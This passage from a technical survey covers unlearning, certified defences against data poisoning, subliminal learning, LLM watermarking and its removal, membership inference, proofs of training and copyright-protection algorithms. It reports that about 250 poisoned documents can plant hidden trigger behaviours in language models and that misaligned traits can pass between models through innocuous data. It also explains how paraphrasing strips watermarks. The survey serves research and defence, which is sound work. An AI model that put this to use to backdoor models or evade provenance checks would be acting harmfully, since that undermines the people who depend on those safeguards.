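Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built language models of up to 37 billion parameters from separate modules called experts. Each data owner trains an expert on private data alongside a frozen public model, and a router selects which experts process each token. Deleting an expert and its router entry removes everything the model learned from that owner's dataset, without retraining. This works for a whole dataset but not for one document within it, and it doesn't affect any copy in the public data. The developer can also tune the router on public texts that resemble each owner's data. Because a classifier trained on that data picks the texts, some trace of the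 data could then remain in the other router entries.

The other design replays the training run. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the software logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To remove a record, it goes back to a copy of the model saved before the record's first use and repeats the run from there, replacing the record with a blank that has zero weight. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run without the records. This works only if the developer kept the log from the beginning and uses the same hardware and software. It can also take nearly as long as the original run. If 100 records are scattered at random, the earliest one appears on average about 1% of the way through, so the software has to repeat the other 99%.

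The order of training also matters for methods that need less compute. A common one is gradient ascent, which adjusts the finished model to make the forget set less probable. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, for a simple regression model, that two models trained on the same data in different orders diverge exponentially fast under gradient ascent. After enough steps, they can't both match the retrained model.

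Even perfect removal of some people's data can expose other people's. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions and observing how the results change.

### Approximate certificates and their assumptions

Approximate methods modify the trained model and add noise to hide what remains of the forget set. The amount of noise needed depends on how far the forget set could have moved the model. Most early proofs assume a convex loss. The loss is the number that training minimises, and a convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so one can calculate how far deleting a record shifts the lowest point. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but neural networks don't. Later proofs drop convexity but require a smooth loss, and most also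 need a known limit on how quickly its slope changes, which is hard to compute for a modern network.

Koloskova and colleagues removed these assumptions. Their main method shrinks the model's list of parameters to a maximum length C₀ and then fine-tunes it on the remaining data for T steps, with clipped gradients and fresh noise at every step. If γ is the learning rate and C₁ the clipping limit, a noise variance of

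σ² = 9 · log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning when ε is below 3 · log(1/δ). The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, because clipping limits each step directly.

The method is harder to apply to larger models because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, Koloskova and colleagues used a variant of this method on a network with 20,000 parameters. They set C₀ to 20 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each parameter. The noise vector in one step therefore has a length of about 35, which is greater than the length of the model's parameter vector. Accuracy fell almost to zero and recovered during ordinary fine-tuning. Across these tests, the method needed 23 passes over the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. With a billion parameters,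 the same noise per parameter would give a vector of length about 7,900.

Their largest test used an image network pretrained on public data and removed the influence of records only from a small part added at the end. On CIFAR-100, removal took 32 passes and retraining took 34. No certificate of this kind seems to cover a whole large generative model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, says that most of the theory still concerns convex losses and models with few parameters, and the fundamental limits are largely unknown.

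The word "certified" can also refer to a measured failure rate. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often an image model still produces an unwanted concept, calculated from sampled outputs and the error rates of two classifiers. This limit comes with a confidence level, but it does not limit the influence of any training image.

### Certifying an answer by vote

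Separate shards can also protect against poisoned data, which an attacker plants or alters to change a model's behaviour. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assign each record to a shard by a fixed rule that depends only on that record, train one classifier on each shard, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. Adding or deleting one record therefore changes only one shard and at most one vote.

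Suppose 21 models vote on what a banking assistant should do next. Fifteen choose "show balance" and six choose "ask a question". Each changed vote can move from the leader to the runner-up. After four changes the count is 11 to 10 and the answer is the same, but a fifth could reverse it, so the certificate is 4. In general, the certificate is half the gap between the two leading answers, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Replacing a record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new version may enter another.

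This guarantee has no ε or δ, so if the attacker stays within the limit, the probability of a different answer is zero, whatever the planted records contain. The proof assumes that one bad record gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. It requires training to be repeatable, with fixed random seeds. Each certificate covers only one input, so a prompt that contains an attacker's secret trigger phrase needs its own vote and may have a much lower certified limit.

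In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to text. The models vote on each token before any of them continues, and a passage's certificate is the lowest of its tokens' certificates. Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker can't force one specific harmful answer, which is often easier than certifying that the answer won't change at all. In the banking example, no model voted for "transfer money". An attacker needs eight changes to make it win, by 8 votes to 7 and 6, although five are enough to produce some other answer.

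The largest test split 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 small language models. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a wrong tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But one answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3.

Longer text is harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker trained sets of 20 models on human preference data, and 20 votes can protect against at most nine changes to that data. Under the basic voting rule, the part of an answer that nine changes couldn't alter averaged at most half a token. For one change, it averaged about six tokens. The system resisted a real attack much better than the certificates guarantee. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the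 case where a single model was most vulnerable.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the models also train on. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, a developer would need a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models, all agreeing. Splitting VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens among them would give each about 26 billion. Ghitu and Wicker certified against close to 250 changes only for fine-tuning data, and their certificates assume that nobody poisoned the model beforehand. VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover 250 documents either, since it stops giving useful protection at thirteen sequences.

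Improving the voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean records to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate much more than about N/n poisoned records among N. Voting already comes within a constant factor of this limit. If a language model needs a tenth of the available data to perform well, the data can be split among only ten voters, and even a unanimous vote can tolerate at most five changes.

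### Deciding which records to credit

If a record has little enough influence, the developer might also owe its author no acknowledgement. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a definition in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*. The algorithm publishes its result and a list of the records it credits. For every record z, either the algorithm always credits z, or its results when it doesn't credit z have almost the same distribution as if z had never been in the data. "Almost the same" means within ε and δ, as in DP.

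A DP algorithm meets this definition without crediting any records. Other algorithms can meet it by crediting a few. A support vector machine, for example, separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap, and only the points at the edge of the gap determine its position. If the algorithm credits those points, removing any other point does not change the gap.

Livni and colleagues prove that any classification task that is learnable in the standard theoretical sense can be learned with ε and δ at zero while crediting few records. The number of credited records grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. But the list of these records may reveal whose data mattered. If the choice of credited records must also satisfy DP, a task that can't be learned under DP requires crediting at least about 1/α records, where α is the permitted error rate. For a fixed type of task, that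 is roughly the number needed to learn from the credited records alone.

These theorems concern classifiers, and the definition covers only one record at a time. If a hundred websites have copied a poem, a model trained with differential privacy might reproduce it and still satisfy the definition, because removing any one copy would have made little difference.

### Influence that the content doesn't show

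Deleting every document about something a model shouldn't learn can fail to keep the model from learning it, as experiments on subliminal learning show. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the effect, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers often answers "cats" when asked for its favourite animal. In some experiments, misaligned behaviour has passed from teacher to student in the same way.

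The numbers carry the trait because the instruction slightly changes the probability of each one. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the real instruction predicts the teacher's answers better than any other, on average over the possible data. They then searched for instructions that fit sets of 10,000 answers. In 18 of 20 runs, the text they recovered contained the name of the right animal.

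The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model, and some models don't show it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that it also occurs without low-rank fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues could sometimes recover the trait from data that hadn't changed the student, so the signal can be present even when a student doesn't learn from it.

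A filter that deletes every document about cats would leave these numbers in the training data. Filters for hazardous topics could miss similar data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that deleting a list of examples can also fail to remove a topic, because the model can learn it from the examples that remain. They therefore want separate names for removing the effect of given records and removing everything that teaches a behaviour. The second task is judged against a model trained without any example of the behaviour, and usually nobody can list all of those examples. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fact or capability may come from records that nobody has identified.

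A DP bound doesn't depend on a record's content, so it limits the influence of a page of numbers as much as that of a page about cats. It also extends to a student model trained on the output of a DP-trained teacher. Generating that output is post-processing, so the original ε still limits what the student can learn from any one of the teacher's training records. But the bound weakens when it has to cover many records together. If each of the 10,000 answers in the cat experiment is its own privacy unit, an ε of 2 gives no useful limit on their combined effect. To limit the trait itself, the student's developer would have to treat all of the teacher's output as one unit.

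## Proving where outputs and training data came from

Text written by one model often ends up in the training data of another, as the numbers did in the cat experiment, and a reader usually can't tell. Finding out which model produced a given output is a separate problem from finding out which data trained a given model. The theorems that help with these problems mostly limit how often a test is wrong about a source, and they don't limit how often a model produces harmful output.

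### A watermark built from a secret key

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the developer's software adds to text as the model generates it. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows how to add one without noticeably changing the text. The scheme treats text as a string of bits, about 17 per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The developer holds a secret key. Before the model writes bit j, a pseudorandom function turns the key and the position j into a number u between 0 and 1. This number looks random to anyone without the key, but the developer can recompute it at any time. If the model gives the value 1 a probability of p, the software writes 1 when u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. Since u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bit is 1 with probability p, as it would be without the watermark.

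To test a text, the developer computes the same numbers again and scores each bit:

score = ln(1/u) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0

In a text written without the key, u is independent of the bit, and the average score per bit is 1. In watermarked text, ones tend to occur with low values of u and zeros with high values, which raises the average to 1 + 0.69H, where H is the bit's entropy, a measure of unpredictability that runs from 0 for a certain bit to 1 for a coin flip. A thousand coin-flip bits would score about 1,690 with the watermark. Without it, they would score about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32. The test can be run without the prompt or the model.

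If every answer used the same numbers, users could spot the pattern by comparing answers. The software therefore writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness, then feeds that opening into the function along with the key. The answer doesn't mark where the opening ends, so the detector tries every position.

### False positives, undetectability and forgery

The detector flags a text if the n bits after some opening score more than n + λ√n, where λ (lambda) sets how strict the test is. For text written independently of the key, Christ and colleagues prove that each opening causes a false alarm with probability at most (4/5)^λ. With λ at 100 and a text of 17,000 bits, or about 1,000 tokens, the total chance of a false alarm over all openings is at most 3.5 in a million. This bound applies to any human writer, whatever their style. However, at this setting, even 17,000 watermarked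 bits that were each as unpredictable as a coin flip would normally fall short of the threshold, so the proof guarantees detection only for much longer texts.

Practical detectors need less text because they use the exact distribution of the score. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that scores whole tokens. For 400 tokens without a watermark, the expected total score is 400, and the chance of reaching 500 is about 1.6 in a million.

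Undetectability means that no efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after sending many prompts of its choice. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. An undetectable watermark can't noticeably lower the quality of the text. It also can't noticeably change how often the model gives harmful answers, because a classifier that found a clear difference would have detected the watermark.

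The limit on false positives covers only text that is independent of the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that it therefore does not cover text from an honest user who heavily reworks a model's answer, or from someone trying to frame the developer. They ask for unforgeability, which means that nobody should be able to produce a flagged text that is far from everything the model gave them.

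In the 2023 scheme, anyone with the detection key can also watermark their own text, so forgery becomes a bigger problem when the public can run the detector. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a digital signature, which takes a secret key to create but only a public key to check. The model writes a short block of tokens normally, then the software signs it and hides the signature in the following text, one bit per block. For each bit, the model keeps generating candidates for the next block until one has a hash (a short digital fingerprint) that matches the bit. An error-correcting code makes up for a limited number of places where the text is too predictable to produce a match.

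Fairoze's 2026 Berkeley dissertation, *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, describes this scheme as the first watermark for language models that is both publicly detectable and unforgeable. The unforgeability theorem guarantees only that a flagged text shares at least one block with a genuine output. The signature covers only that block, so someone could copy the block and embed its signature again in their own text.

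Lin and colleagues narrow this gap by making each block carry a signature of the previous block, along with a digest that tolerates some changed bits. Every block of a flagged text except the last must then be close to the model's output.

### Why rewriting can remove a watermark

Small edits can also void a signature's detection guarantee. With blocks of 10 tokens and an encoded signature of 400 bits, one signed passage in the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues takes 4,010 tokens, and the theorem guarantees detection only if 8,020 consecutive tokens survive unchanged. Hiding several bits in each block would reduce both numbers. The scheme of Lin and colleagues tolerates substitutions, but adding one word near the beginning can misalign all later blocks, and then the theorem no longer applies.

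*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest theorem for edited text. It covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, even by an attacker who has the detection key. But it relies on a new conjecture about scrambled codes, and the share of edits it tolerates is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token. If the text is half as unpredictable, the guarantee covers about 1/128 as many edits. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) still calls the theory for such edits "far from satisfactory".

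Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can survive an attacker who can judge whether an answer is still good and can make small random changes that often keep it good. Most prompts have a huge number of good answers, and only a small share of them can count as watermarked, or the detector would raise too many false alarms. If small changes can lead from any good answer to most of the others, making enough changes will almost certainly produce an answer without the watermark. The attacker needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the original. If a prompt has only one good answer, that answer can't carry a watermark.

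In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that a watermark that works like an error-correcting code can survive random changes to just under half of its bits, but no more. Replacing every bit with a coin flip changes about half of them and leaves a random string with no trace of the original. A detector that flagged this string would have to flag random strings in general. One routine image edit was enough to reach the limit for a leading image watermark.

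In practice, removing a watermark takes little skill. Milis and colleagues had a small language model paraphrase watermarked answers without access to the detector, and this removed the watermark in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on the scheme. Finding a watermark is therefore much stronger evidence of where a text came from than not finding one.

The Berkeley dissertation shows that a public watermark for images could be robust if a program reliably assigned similar codes to similar images and different codes to different ones. Current programs don't do this reliably. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) reports that attackers can make the best of them give the same code to different images.

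### Testing whether a document was in the training data

A writer who suspects that a developer trained a model on their work can try to extract the work from the model, and a long exact copy is strong evidence. Extraction fails for most documents, so the remaining option is a membership test, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues that such a test should be judged by how many training records it finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

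An outsider usually can't measure the test's false positive rate, which is the chance that it would accuse a model that had never trained on the document. Measuring it requires otherwise identical models trained without the document, and the accuser can't train those without the developer's data. Documents published after the model's training ended are a common substitute, but they may differ in subject or style, and that alone may make them harder for the model to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) calls proofs of this kind unsound.

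Membership inference tests make their worst errors on documents that resemble the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag records that are similar to a training record but were never in the data. A developer in court could use this to discredit the test. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer a method that limits the expected share of wrong accusations among the records a test flags. Even if that share is 5%, a judge can't use the method to determine whether the one document in dispute was wrongly flagged.

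A writer can avoid the problem by making a random choice before publication. Suppose she prepares 1,000 versions of an article that differ only in a meaningless detail, such as a long reference number. She picks one at random, publishes it and keeps the other 999 secret. Once the model is out, she computes the probability it gives to each version. If the model did not train on the published version, that version is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose two secret versions score at least as high as the published one. The p-value is then

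p = (1 + 2)/(1 + 999) = 0.003

so a model that had never trained on the published version would give a result this strong at most three times in a thousand. The calculation needs no assumption about how the model works or what else it trained on. The writer does have to report every test she runs. If she marks 100 articles and reports only the best result, an innocent model has a 26% chance of producing a p-value of 0.003 or less. The model may also have learned the marked version from a copy on another website, so the test identifies the text but not where the developer got it.

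People who publish a benchmark can use the order of its questions in the same way, if they shuffled the questions before publishing. They compare the probability the model gives to the published order with the probabilities it gives to, say, 9,999 other random orders. If the published order has the highest probability, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. The test is invalid for a benchmark sorted by topic or difficulty, because a model might give that order a higher probability without having seen it.

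Differential privacy limits how well any such test can work. With VaultGemma's factor of 7.4, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has at most a 0.74% chance of detecting any one training sequence. A writer whose test finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the developer left her work out of the training data.

### Commitments and proofs of training

A cooperative developer can offer cryptographic evidence instead. The first step is a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the dataset without revealing it. In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. Changing any document changes that value. To show later that a document was in a dataset with as many records as VaultGemma's, the developer would need to reveal only the document and about 34 hashes.

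A commitment doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the data. To prove that, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for a method that trains decision trees. The verifier learns that the developer knows a dataset that matches the commitment and produces the committed model under the stated training algorithm. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the model.

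*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to prove that a language model was fine-tuned on a specific dataset. The trainer commits to the dataset and the starting model, then draws each batch in a way the verifier can check. For every update, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed data and that the software computed the change correctly. The software then combines these proofs into one short proof.

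Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the results so far. The largest models in the survey are language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and their proofs cover only the fine-tuning of a small add-on while the rest of the model stays fixed. One training step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about a month. These proofs don't show what data the fixed part was trained on.

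Proofs of full training are still limited to small networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image network. The paper's own system handles the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds. It proves that a committed model gets a certain score on texts an auditor chose after the commitment, but it doesn't show which data trained the model.

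A proof that the developer followed DP-SGD would be especially useful because outsiders could rely on the DP guarantee without trusting the developer's software. The largest model that Xia and colleagues list for such proofs has 11.2 million parameters, and the fastest rate they list is 0.34 seconds per example on one processor core. VaultGemma is about 90 times as large as that model and processed some 52 billion examples. Even at the fastest rate, proving its training would take about 560 years on one core.

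The same technique can prove which model produced an answer, and this use is much more developed. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Unlike a watermark, the proof is a separate file, so anyone can copy the answer without it.

Proving that a developer did not use certain data is harder than proving that they did. A high p-value can't prove that a document was not used, because the test may have missed it. With a proof of the whole training run, the developer could also prove that the document's hash is missing from the committed dataset. But a hash identifies only exact copies, so this proof would not rule out a version with one changed comma, a summary, or an answer from another model that had trained on the document.

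## Copying: near access-freeness

To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner of a work has to show that the defendant had access to it and that the alleged copy is substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe. A developer who trained a model on a novel can't deny access, but may be able to prove that the model is hardly more likely to reproduce the novel than a model trained without it. Vyas and colleagues call this property near access-freeness (NAF).

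### The definition and its bound

For each protected work C, choose a reference model safe_C that had no access to C. A model p is k-NAF on a prompt x if, for every protected work C and every output y that p can produce,

log₂( p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ) ≤ k

The maximum divergence between the two models, in bits, is the largest value of the left-hand side over all outputs. If k is 0, the model behaves exactly like the reference. Each additional bit in k doubles the limit on how many times more probable an output can be under the model than under the reference.

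Summing over the outputs in a set E gives the bound in its common form, with 2^k as the factor and no δ:

P(E) ≤ 2^k · P_ref(E)

For copyright, E is the set of outputs that a court would find substantially similar to C. If k is 10, the factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if the reference model produces an output in E with probability 10⁻³⁰, the generative model does so with probability at most about 10⁻²⁷.

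The most direct reference is a model trained on everything except C, but a developer would need a separate one for every protected work. A model trained only on licensed data, or only on data from before C existed, would also work. The developer also has to decide how much text or art counts as one work. Vyas and colleagues would count a single painting as one work, but not an artist's whole output, because copyright doesn't protect a style. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024), Chen, Kairouz and colleagues ask whether the unit for Harry Potter should be a chapter, a volume or the series. They also warn that a developer with more resources could train a better reference model and so report a smaller k.

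### How NAF differs from differential privacy

NAF resembles differential privacy with k in place of ε, but the two protect different things. If a chatbot reveals someone's diagnosis, a paraphrase does as much harm as a quotation, and even one bit may be too much to reveal. Copyright protects only the way a work expresses its ideas, so a few bits of influence are unlikely to amount to a copy. The NAF condition is stricter than protecting expression requires, because it limits every output, including one that takes only a fact from the work. Chen and colleagues call this unnecessarily pessimistic.

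The guarantee from DP training covers the model's parameters, so it still holds if a developer publishes them. NAF covers only outputs. A model could store its whole training set in its parameters and still be NAF if it never output the protected parts. The NAF bound also applies to each answer separately, so a user may be able to piece a work together from many answers.

DP needs added randomness, such as the noise in DP-SGD, while NAF needs only the randomness a generative model already uses to sample its answers, and the developer can use any training method. The probabilities in the NAF bound come from the particular models the developer has trained, whereas a DP bound averages over all the models that training could have produced.

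NAF also sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, which *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) considers a better fit for copyright than a two-sided limit. Suppose two models have each memorized a different work, and each prints its own work 1% of the time and the other's 0.01% of the time. A NAF model can print each work about 0.01% of the time, with a k of only 0.014 bits. A two-sided limit would also restrict how far the probability of a work could fall below the 1% of the model that memorized it. Any probability chosen for that work would then differ from that of one of the two models by a factor of at least 10.

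A DP guarantee with δ = 0 implies NAF if the reference model is trained by the same procedure without the work, but NAF doesn't imply DP. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether NAF methods have any advantage over DP training. Vyas and colleagues report values of k from about 10 to 1,000 bits for their NAF models, and DP training with a guarantee that weak might reduce accuracy only a little. VaultGemma's ε of 2 corresponds to only 2.9 bits for a single sequence, ignoring δ, and covers any number of answers. However, when Chen and colleagues tested DP training as a way to achieve NAF, it reduced accuracy significantly.

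### The CP algorithm

Vyas and colleagues achieve NAF with an algorithm called CP, for copy protection. The developer splits the training data into two parts so that each protected work is in only one of them, and trains a model on each part. Call the models q₁ and q₂. For each output, CP takes the smaller of the two probabilities, then divides by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

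If only one model has memorized a work, the other assigns it a very low probability, and CP uses the lower probability. The developer doesn't need to know which works are copyrighted or which part of the training data contains them.

The value of k depends on how much the two models overlap. The minimum is never larger than q₁(y) or q₂(y), so p(y) is at most 1/Z times either of them, and k is at most log₂(1/Z). The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is their total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of |q₁(y) − q₂(y)| over all outputs. For each output, |q₁ − q₂| equals q₁ + q₂ minus twice the minimum. Summing this over all outputs gives 2·TV = 2 − 2Z, so Z = 1 − TV and

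k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV)

Suppose there are three possible outputs, the first is a protected work, and only q₁ trained on it.

| | Protected work | Second output | Third output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| q₂ | 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.501 |
| CP model | 0.002 | 0.599 | 0.399 | 1 |

The overlap Z is 0.501, so k is about 1 bit. The work's probability falls from 50% to about 0.2%, twice its probability under the model trained without it. The other two outputs have almost the same probabilities as under q₂. In general, the total variation distance from the CP model to either q₁ or q₂ is never greater than the distance between q₁ and q₂.

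A second version of CP uses the geometric mean √(q₁q₂) instead of the minimum. It limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the model's own outputs, rather than the maximum log-ratio. In the example, the KL version has a k of about 0.8 bits, which looks better than 1 bit, but it outputs the protected work 3.1% of the time. The average can stay low even when one improbable output becomes 31 times as probable. Values of k are therefore comparable only if they use the same divergence.

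### Applying CP to text

Nobody can calculate Z for whole texts because it is a sum over every possible text, so Vyas and colleagues applied CP to one token at a time. They used two language models trained on separate parts of C4, a collection of web pages. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original (a loss of 3.16 against 3.2 for models with 350 million parameters), probably because combining models averages out some of their errors.

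The per-token values of k add up over a text. Chen and colleagues found roughly linear growth when they applied the method to GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical abstracts. The reference probability of a long passage also shrinks with every token, so the bound is useful if k grows more slowly than the passage's improbability. In the C4 experiment, k averaged 7% of next-token entropy for the larger models and 13% for models with 125 million parameters. If a passage matched the 7% average throughout, a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would give a bound of about 10⁻⁹³.

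The average doesn't describe memorized passages, because the two models' predictions differ most where only one model has memorized the text. Suppose q₁ gives the next memorized token a probability of 99% and q₂ gives it 5%. The minimum for that token is 0.05, and the minimums for all other tokens add up to at most 0.01. After renormalising, the memorized token has a probability of at least 83%. If this happened for 50 tokens in a row, the combined model would output the passage about once in 9,000 attempts, while q₂ would output it with a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁵. The theorem still holds, but k is over 200 bits here.

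CP seems to reduce copying in practice. Chen and colleagues repeated 600 training examples 40 times each and prompted the models with the first ten tokens. With token-level CP, the continuations were much less similar to the originals.

### CP-k: rejecting suspicious outputs

CP-k, the other algorithm from Vyas and colleagues, can use a model p trained on all the data. It draws a complete output y from p and computes log₂(p(y)/q(y)) for each reference model q. If any value exceeds a threshold k, CP-k discards the output and draws again.

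If the share of draws it accepts is ν (nu), the final model is NAF with

k + log₂(1/ν) bits

The second term is needed because discarding some outputs makes all the others more probable. In the three-output example, suppose p is q₁ and the threshold is 1 bit. The protected work is 500 times as probable under q₁ as under q₂, a ratio of about 9 bits, so CP-k always rejects it. It accepts the other half of the draws, so the second term is 1 bit and the guarantee is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

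A lower threshold can therefore make the guarantee worse. If lowering it from 3 bits to 1 cuts the accepted share from a half to a sixteenth, the total rises from 4 bits to 5. When Chen and colleagues set a threshold of 1 in a test on Stack Overflow posts, k was still above 1 for most prompts. They could lower k further by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random.

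Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image model trained on CIFAR-10. They added many copies of two images, together about 2% of the data, to represent copyrighted works. The ordinary model often reproduced both. They trained the reference models on separate halves of the data, with one of the two images in each half. With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the protected model was a copy. The log-ratios formed two separate groups, and the higher group contained only copies, so the threshold removed little else.

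The guarantee is just under 501 bits, which lets the model's probability of producing the work be up to about 10¹⁵¹ times the reference model's. This may still be meaningful for an exact copy, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a reference model would produce any particular CIFAR-10 image with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which puts the bound below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. But they give no such estimate for the much larger set of images that merely look similar to the work.

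### Splitting the data

CP does not protect a work that gets into both halves of the data. Suppose q₁ and q₂ both print the work half the time and are otherwise identical. Then TV is 0, k is 0, and the combined model also prints the work half the time. The theorem still holds, but neither model is a valid reference, so a small k is meaningful only with evidence that no protected work is in both halves.

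If a work appears in up to m training documents, the developer can split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part is free of the work, then train a model on each part and take the minimum over the models. For a poem that appears on nine websites, this takes ten models, each trained on about a tenth of the data. Grouping documents by author or content before the split may keep all the copies in one part and avoid the extra models. However, Chen and colleagues consider it impossible to isolate everything derived from a work on the internet, where excerpts, quotations and fan fiction are common.

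The models also have to overlap enough. If q₁ and q₂ have no possible answers in common, Z is 0 and no model is NAF for any finite k. Even when the overlap is high, k grows with the length of the text. If the two models overlap by 90% at every token, k is 0.15 bits per token, or about 30 bits after 200 tokens. Vyas and colleagues made their image models more similar by training them with the same random noise, which doesn't give either model access to the other's images.

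### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a powerful "risky" model, which may have memorized protected works, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. This avoids splitting the data, and the developer can use an existing model as the risky one without retraining it or knowing what it was trained on. In the main test, the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe one was TinyComma 1.8B, which He, Hayase and colleagues trained for the purpose.

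For each token, the method looks for the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's stays within a budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

p(y) ∝ p_safe(y)^(1−β) · p_risky(y)^β

The weight β is as large as the budget allows. If the risky model's own distribution is within the budget, β is 1 and the method uses that distribution unchanged. If the budget is zero, β is 0 and the token comes from the safe model. KL divergences add up across tokens, so a budget of k for each of T tokens limits the whole answer to K = kT. He et al. measure this limit in nats, each worth 1.44 bits.

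Any budget one token leaves unused carries over to later tokens. With an allowance of 1.5 nats per token, a first token that uses 0.2 leaves 2.8 for the second. The prompt can also reduce the budget before the answer begins. The method computes the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each prompt token and subtracts the average of the five largest from the budget. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, the risky model predicts it far better than the safe one, so the subtraction pushes the first few tokens of the answer, where copying most often starts, towards the safe model.

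He et al. prompted the models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared 200-token continuations with the originals. They also had the models write biographies and checked the claims against web search results. In the table, a near copy is a continuation in which a large share of the words also appear in the original in the same order. Another language model graded fluency.

| Setting | Total budget K (nats) | Near copies | Longest copied run, average (words) | Fluency (1 to 5) | Correct claims |
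|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | none | 0% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9% |
| k = 0.1 | 20 | 0% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 10% |
| k = 0.5 | 100 | 0% | 1.7 | 3.5 | 24% |
| k = 1.5 | 300 | 0% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 48% |
| k = 5 | 1,000 | 4.3% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 53% |
| k = 20 | 4,000 | 21.4% | 10.6 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Risky model alone | no limit | 23.0% | 10.7 | 4.0 | 52% |

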